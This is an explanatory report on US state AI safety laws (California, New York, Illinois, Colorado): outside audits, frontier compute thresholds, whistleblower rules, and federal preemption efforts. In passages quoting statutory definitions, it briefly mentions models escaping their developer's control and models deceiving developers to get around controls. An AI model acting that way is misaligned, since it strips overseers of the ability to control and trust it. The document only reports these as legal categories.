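# State AI laws on outside audits, auditors and children's safety, and the contest with federal preemption

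## What an AI audit is and how federal law can override state law

Since 2024, legislators in several US states have tried to require outside checks of AI companies and safeguards on the chatbots that minors use. Illinois enacted the first requirement for yearly audits of the largest AI developers in July 2026, and California followed in September with rules for the auditors. Over the same period, the White House and members of Congress have tried to block such laws or replace them with a single national standard. Understanding the dispute requires some terms from auditing and from the constitutional law that decides whether state or federal rules apply when both governments claim authority over a subject.

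### Testing a model and auditing a company

People use "audit" for two jobs. A risk evaluation measures how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. A compliance audit checks whether a company does what a law or its own published policy requires.

An evaluator and a compliance auditor would take different approaches to the risk that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The evaluator would ask the model questions a weapon maker might ask, perhaps once with the safeguards off and once with them on, and judge how much the answers would actually help. The compliance auditor would start from the company's promises. If the company had promised to run that test before every release, the auditor would look for the test records, compare their dates with the release date, and ask who read the results and what they did next.

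The two jobs can produce opposite results for the same company. A developer that promised little and kept its promises passes a compliance audit no matter what its model can do, while a developer with a harmless model fails if it skipped a test it had promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private auditing industry under public supervision and warns that auditing depends on having meaningful standards to audit against. Its definition of an audit includes both jobs, so auditors would verify a company's claims and also evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards.

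The Illinois statute is narrower. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The audit clause does not require the auditor to test the model again. The audit is still a significant change from earlier state laws, which relied on companies' own accounts. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that the processes work as intended.

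Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, though the auditor's task is more modest. Readers can easily make the same mistake with a clean compliance report on an AI company, taking "the company followed its plan" to mean "the model is safe".

### Independence, access and liability

Financial auditing is the usual model for AI auditing because it solves a similar problem. Investors cannot inspect a company's ledgers, so an outside accountant inspects them and signs an opinion that investors can rely on. How far they should trust it depends on how independent the accountant is, what the accountant gets to see, and what happens to an accountant who gets it wrong.

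An independent auditor has no stake in the audit's result, but the company under audit usually hires and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act stopped audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the firms, but conflicts of interest have persisted.

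The Illinois General Assembly adopted part of this approach. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose going further, with mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay for audits.

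Access means what the auditor gets to see. A financial auditor can ask for bank records and question staff. An AI auditor with equivalent access would see the model's internals, records of how the company trained it and minutes of safety decisions, and could interview employees. But as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers could only send questions to a model and read the replies, as any customer can. The Illinois auditor is to receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Those limits protect trade secrets and security, but they also make it harder for anyone to re-examine the auditor's work later.

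Liability means that an auditor is legally responsible for a careless or dishonest report. Investors can sue an accountant who certified false figures in a share offering, and the oversight board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. AI auditors have not faced comparable liability. In a letter opposing a California bill on AI auditors, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups complained mainly about this. They wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, and called today's AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The letter appears in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a companion bill on auditing standards. The committee concluded instead that the main obstacle to audit requirements had been the lack of rules on who may audit, by what standard and with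 what accountability, and that legislators could supply those rules.

If liability is so strict that one honest mistake can ruin a firm, few firms will take on audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, and a supervisory body that can withdraw accreditation from those who do not.

### Which companies and which harms the laws cover

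The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The Illinois law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training in which the model learns from scored attempts). A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In Illinois, developers below that revenue threshold still have some duties, such as publishing basic facts about a new model and reporting serious incidents. Only large developers have the heavier duties, including the safety framework and the audit.

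The compute and revenue thresholds each make up for a weakness in the other. A company can calculate the computing power for a model before anyone has tested what the model can do, so the compute threshold gives an early and fairly objective signal. Used alone, it could impose the full set of duties on a university or small start-up that had rented a great deal of hardware. A revenue threshold alone would cover supermarkets and banks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* reports that lawmakers raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opposition.

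It is hard to establish how many companies this leaves, because companies generally keep their training compute secret. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number at roughly five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, relies on outside estimates of training compute and finds only three models above 10^26 operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Either way, a firm that specialises in frontier audits can hardly avoid depending on a handful of clients, which may weaken its independence.

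In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). He credited better algorithms and warned that the threshold alone can miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25, which the European Union already uses. Models trained below 10^26 are a serious problem for the state laws. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, but the duties to assess and report on particular models apply only to frontier models, and some of the strongest systems on sale apparently do not qualify.

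There is no obvious better measure. Brundage and colleagues would define frontier models by performance, as those within a year of the best, because capability is closer to the actual risk. That requires agreement on the tests and someone to keep them current. Some company scientists have discussed pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw drawbacks in using them to set limits. Loss also does not reflect what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. California requires its Department of Technology to advise the legislature every year on whether the definitions still fit (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

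A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escape the control of its developer or user. The Illinois definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

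A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far short of this definition. Brundage and colleagues compared the California and New York statutes with their own list of risks and found that the statutes do not cover emotional dependence, self-harm or similar effects. States have therefore written separate laws to protect minors, which use different definitions and cover different companies.

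### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties the supreme law of the land. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Lawyers call this preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress explicitly bars state regulation in a statute, as the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 does for the prices, routes and services of airlines. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state law, as with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. Conflict preemption occurs when it is impossible to obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. For instance, federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same warning label as the brand-name version, so a state cannot penalise the generic's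 maker for failing to add a stronger warning.

Preemption also varies in how much state law it displaces. Floor preemption displaces weaker state rules but allows stronger ones. The federal minimum wage works this way, and many states set a higher one. Ceiling preemption bars stronger state rules as well. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, prohibits states from adding their own requirements for slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a California law on the treatment of pigs that could not walk. If Congress required an AI audit every two years, a state could still require a yearly audit under floor preemption but not under ceiling preemption. Floor preemption can be difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which rule is stronger, and a shallow yearly audit is hard to compare with a deep one every two years.

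A savings clause lists the state laws that a federal statute leaves in force. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, but its savings clauses would keep protections for minors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Two California bills proposed in 2026 would require chatbot companies to hire an auditor every year for children's safety. Such a rule is both a protection for minors and a third-party audit duty, so a court would have to decide whether the federal law overrides it, unless Congress settled the question in the text.

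Preemption requires a federal law that can override state law. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct agencies to use powers that Congress or the Constitution has already given them, but it cannot create new law for the states. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, therefore works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

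A later president can also cancel an order at will. The 10^26 threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, as CSIS notes. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the threshold now applies to companies because state legislatures wrote it into statutes.

A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law if Congress gave the agency authority to make it, but a policy statement ordinarily only announces how the agency reads the law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal regulation implicitly displaces state statutes such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. The strength of this conflict argument depends on what the existing federal statute requires. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center,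 a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

Opponents can also challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to the local benefit. The doctrine still allows some state rules that affect companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although producers in other states bore most of the cost.

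## 2024 to 2025: transparency laws pass after audit requirements are removed

California legislators put a requirement for yearly outside audits in two bills before Illinois enacted one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill in September 2024. He signed the second a year later, after its author had removed the requirement. New York's law on frontier models also passed after its audit requirement was removed.

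### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered AI models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

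The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with every duty in the bill's main section, not only whether the company followed its own protocol. One of those duties was to take reasonable care against critical harm, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. The developer would have had to publish a redacted audit report and give the attorney general the full version on request.

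The bill gave a state agency until January 2027, a year after the audit duty was to begin, to write binding requirements on auditors' independence and methods. Until then, auditors would have had to follow "best practices" in a field that had few. For an earlier draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* had proposed starting audits in 2028, which would have left time to write the rules first.

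If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million, in addition to damages. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An audit report would have been useful evidence for either side on all of these points. Auditors also faced penalties if they intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules.

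Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and he rejected the view that California should leave AI regulation to the federal government.

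He did not mention the audits. His objection to the compute threshold is also hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which uses the same threshold and adds a revenue test that reserves the heaviest duties for the largest companies. Trade groups used his own argument against that bill, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, but he signed it. He probably cared more about how heavy the duties were than about the threshold that triggered them.

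### What the governor's experts said about outside assessment

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, was published in June 2025. It took no position on any bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify", under which companies should disclose more about their models and others should be able to check what they disclose.

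Bommasani and colleagues gave two reasons why disclosure falls short. The public cannot hold a company to account based on unverified claims. A developer can disclose only what it knows, and developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models. They therefore called third-party risk assessment "essential". Outsiders far outnumber any company's own testers, come from a wider range of backgrounds, and have no commercial ties to the developer.

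Advocates of audits relied on this passage, but it only partly supports them. The working group distinguished third parties from "second-party contractors", whom the developer hires. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays falls somewhere between the two. Most of the group's specific advice concerned independent researchers who test models on their own initiative. Companies' terms of service often prohibit such testing, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or facing a lawsuit. The group recommended a legal safe harbor for these researchers, like the one that protects people who look for security holes in software. It also mentioned certified auditors as possible recipients of confidential information and drew lessons in favour of third-party auditing from the history of other industries, but it did not recommend a yearly compliance audit.

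### SB 53: the audit clause and the law without it

Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the report. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill lacked the outside checks that the working group had emphasised. Wiener agreed to add a requirement for yearly audits from 2030.

The new clause was much narrower than the one in SB 1047. An independent auditor would have reported whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, and listed any passages too vague to assess. The auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in AI model safety. The developer would have kept the full report for five years. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary, and the public only anonymised findings in an annual state report. An auditor who broke the rules would have faced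 a penalty of up to $10,000.

The committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. It accepted that few qualified AI auditors existed and chose 2030 to give the market more than four years to grow.

The clause lasted less than two months. Wiener amended the bill on September 5, 2025, and when it returned to the committee the following week, the committee's staff listed the removal of the audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener went through the amendments without mentioning audits, and no legislator or witness raised them. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said at the hearing that the final changes came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders.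 Neither he nor the committee's staff identified who wanted the audits removed.

Several other checks on what companies say about themselves went at the same time.

| Subject | Committee version, July 2025 | Law as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | From 2030 | None |
| Outside evaluators' work on a new model | Company discloses their access, independence and any limits on what they may say | Company summarises how far they were involved |
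| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Company publishes them | Company sends the state a confidential summary |
| Model reaches a company's own danger threshold for the first time | Company reports it to the state | No report |
| Theft of model weights | Company reports any theft | Company reports it only if someone dies or is hurt |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
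| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 and the Senate passed it 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented it as a blueprint for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework.

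The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the security of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy). The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects, so a weak framework can satisfy it.

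Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

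Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control of a model that results in death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The office may accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

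The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The committee noted that outside testers and auditors have no protection because the September amendments removed contractors.

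The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of any such developer's annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called the sum excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that developers first get at least 60 days to correct violations.

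### New York's RAISE Act and other bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. An earlier version required independent audits of large developers, and in July the California committee called that requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two states' bills. The version that passed gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

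Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in 2026 through S.8828. The amended act largely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and a published framework as its main requirement. It does not require an outside audit. The amendments removed the ban on releasing risky models and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but kept the 72-hour deadline. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

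California legislators also cut audit clauses or left them stalled in two bills on other uses of AI. AB 1018 covered automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or lending, and SB 503 covered AI in health care. In July 2026, after several audit proposals, including some for children's chatbots, the committee reported that California had still not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

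### How strong the objections were

Opponents' most serious argument was that too few competent auditors existed. Commenters on the working group's draft report called outside evaluation immature, with no agreed standards and poor access to the models. Opponents made the same point against AB 1018, and industry groups were still making it in 2026. The worry is reasonable. An unqualified auditor who approves a dangerous company may do more harm than no auditor, because the approval would create the false sense of security that Newsom had warned about.

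The argument is weaker against the clause that Wiener removed. The first audits were more than four years away, and demand for auditors was unlikely to grow much without a law that required audits. A compliance audit is also relatively simple, because it does not depend on agreed tests of a model's dangers, which do not yet exist for many risks. The clause did not define "independent" and, unlike SB 1047, gave no agency the job of setting standards for auditors, but legislators could have filled those gaps before 2030.

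A second objection concerned secrecy. In September 2025 the trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the risk summaries that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services. An auditor with access to unredacted documents would be another target. But the legislature kept the summaries, which go to the state several times a year. The July audit clause would have sent the state only one high-level summary a year. If the risk from the summaries was acceptable, it is hard to reject the audit clause on grounds of secrecy.

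Some legislators worried more generally about slowing the industry down. The committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener how he could be sure the bill would not stifle innovation. The cost of compliance could matter a great deal to a start-up, but it should matter much less to the companies the July clause covered, which had more than $100 million in annual revenue and typically spent hundreds of millions training a single model.

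Newsom's call for evidence seems to favour audits. Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that generate evidence because little is known about frontier models and how companies manage them. A few years of audit reports would have shown whether companies follow their own safety plans and where those plans are too vague to follow. The strongest objection to audits was the shortage of auditors, which was a reason to wait and set standards first.

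### What nobody has to check

Under both laws, developers write their own frameworks and judge whether they are following them. California's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but must first learn of the violation. Nearly all the information the law provides comes from the company itself, through its framework, transparency reports, incident reports and confidential summaries. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not set up routine inspections to check what companies say.

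The main exception is whistleblowing. The law protects employees in risk-related jobs who tell the attorney general that their company skipped a test. This may work well for serious and deliberate violations. It is less likely to catch a safeguard that the company stopped maintaining or a test that it ran badly, because an employee has to notice the problem and decide that reporting it is worth the personal risk.

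A vague framework is even harder to challenge. A company that promises to run "appropriate" tests can defend almost any amount of testing, and a whistleblower would have little to report. The July clause would have required an auditor to identify such promises every year. Without it, a developer has some incentive to keep its framework vague, because the attorney general could later accuse it of breaking any specific commitment.

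## July 2025 to July 2026: federal attempts to block state AI laws without a new statute

While California's legislators were negotiating SB 53 in the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop every state from regulating AI, but failed in the Senate. The White House then pursued much the same aim through lawsuits, conditions on grants, agency statements and pressure on state legislators. These methods can delay a state law or persuade a state to drop one, but none overrides a state law by itself.

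### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes it usually takes to end debate. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget out of such bills. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains that senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition that states would have had to meet to receive additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted the change.

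Senators disagreed about how much money the states would be risking. The final version applied to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new funding, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House* (2025). Split equally among the 56 states and territories, that would have been about $9 million each, which a state that valued its AI laws could have refused. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, maintained that the wording put all $42 billion at risk (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*), and few governors could have refused a share of that.

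The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Its opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, and legislators from all 50 states.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for children's online safety, first opposed the provision and then agreed on a modified version with its main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz. She abandoned the deal less than 24 hours later because, she told the Senate, the states had acted while Congress had passed none of the privacy and AI bills before it (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Early on July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

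The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. But Blackburn objected to any bill that would block state protections before Congress had a replacement, and it still had none in December. House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill late in 2025, but the final text left it out.

### Executive Order 14365: lawsuits and a list of "onerous" laws

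President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), objects to state AI laws on three grounds: that 50 different sets of rules are hard to comply with, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. It calls on Congress to set a national standard and directs federal agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws until Congress does.

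State AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Some news outlets reported that the president had blocked states from passing AI laws, and Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) ridiculed those reports as a failure of basic civics.

The order's most direct method of blocking state AI laws is litigation. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge those laws, and the Justice Department did so in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The task force relies on the attorney general's ordinary power to bring cases for the United States. The order suggests arguing mainly that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal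 regulations preempt it.

The Commerce Clause and preemption arguments are both weak against the frontier laws. The Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes a Commerce Clause challenge difficult, and California's law falls heavily on California's own companies, so it is hard to argue that it discriminates against out-of-state companies. On preemption, there was very little federal regulation of AI models for a state law to conflict with.

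The order also gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of onerous state laws. The list must include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include the California and New York frontier laws, which mainly require companies to publish documents. Commerce relied on its statutory role as an adviser on communications policy. That role allows it to publish its opinion of a state law, but a court would have to decide whether the law violates the Constitution. Courts generally give states more freedom to make companies disclose plain facts about a product than to make them express opinions. Commerce missed the deadline, and *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported in late April that the list had still not appeared.

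### The broadband money

The order also directed Commerce to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks, such as job training, telehealth and help for rural businesses. Because the administration had cut construction costs, about $21 billion of the original $42.45 billion remained after states had planned their networks. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

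Commerce administers the broadband program, and the order relies on that authority. In a March letter, House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) objected that Congress had already decided how states may spend the money, and they worried that the coming guidance would contradict the 2021 statute. Under Supreme Court precedent, conditions on federal grants to states must be clear in the statute and must relate to the purpose of the grant. The 2021 statute has no condition about AI laws. The order directs Commerce to explain how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband projects, apparently to meet the second requirement. It is hard to see how a duty to publish a safety plan for a frontier model would slow the laying of cable in rural areas. Five months before the order, the Senate had also voted almost unanimously to remove a similar condition.

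Commerce has not yet issued the condition, so courts have had nothing to review. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, postponed the guidance in March. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April to expect it within a couple of months, and NTIA head Arielle Roth promised it for the summer. On September 3 the agency released rules for another round of network construction and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", which will also have to name the ineligible states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026). At the end of September, senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance. The delay affects every state, even those without AI laws. It may still discourage some legislators, who cannot tell whether a particular bill would cost their state money.

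Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state might have to promise not to enforce an AI law while it receives the money. The same objection applies wherever Congress did not authorise the condition.

### The communications regulator and the exception for children

The most important instruction for the frontier laws may be the one to the Federal Communications Commission. Its chairman must start a process to decide whether AI developers should report and disclose information under a federal rule that would override conflicting state laws. Such a rule could displace much of what California and New York require, but only if it falls within the commission's authority, which mainly covers communication by wire, radio, satellite and cable. The commission would need to persuade a court that this authority includes safety reports about AI models, and courts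 stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024. The commission's 90 days begin only when Commerce publishes its list, so the missed deadline has delayed this process too.

The order also asked two White House advisers to draft a recommendation to Congress for a law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose to preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or how states buy and use AI themselves.

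The order's child-safety exception limits only what the White House may recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list. ZwillGen and other commentators read the order more broadly, as exempting child safety from the whole federal preemption effort.

### Pressure on Utah and the March 2026 framework

A Utah bill tested the exception within two months. HB 286, introduced by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have required frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and child-protection plans, set civil penalties for noncompliance, and protected employees who reported safety concerns. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that the bill had unanimous support in committee and compared it to New York's RAISE Act.

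On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The office gave no reasons. KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, reported that the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

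The bill died without a final vote. Fiefia blamed the memo in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo had caused enough confusion mid-session to doom the bill. Both supported the bill, so they had reason to blame outsiders, but the unanimous committee vote makes their account plausible.

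The memo did not legally bind Utah's legislators, but it seems to have worked because Republican legislators were reluctant to defy a Republican president. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials had also approached lawmakers in other Republican states to seek changes to their bills. Some Republicans objected. One state legislator complained of "unelected bureaucrats" interfering, and a group of Republican state lawmakers wrote that state-led efforts were consistent with conservative principles.

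The White House's opposition to Utah's HB 286, a transparency bill with child-safety provisions, also went further than some of its allies' arguments. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the executive order, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed each of these federal moves, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president had warned them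 not to.

### Colorado's AI Act and the lawsuits against it

Colorado was the only state the executive order criticised by name. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a place at a school. Companies that developed these systems or used them ("deployers") had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended outcomes that disadvantaged a protected group. Deployers also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact annually. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025.

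The act was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. On April 9, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. The company made six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It argued that the act forced developers to give up the search for objective truth and promote the state's views on matters such as racial justice.

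The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, on equal protection grounds. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act pushed companies to take race and sex into account when they adjusted their systems, because it required them to prevent unintended disparities. It also argued that the act allowed one kind of discrimination while punishing another, because it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

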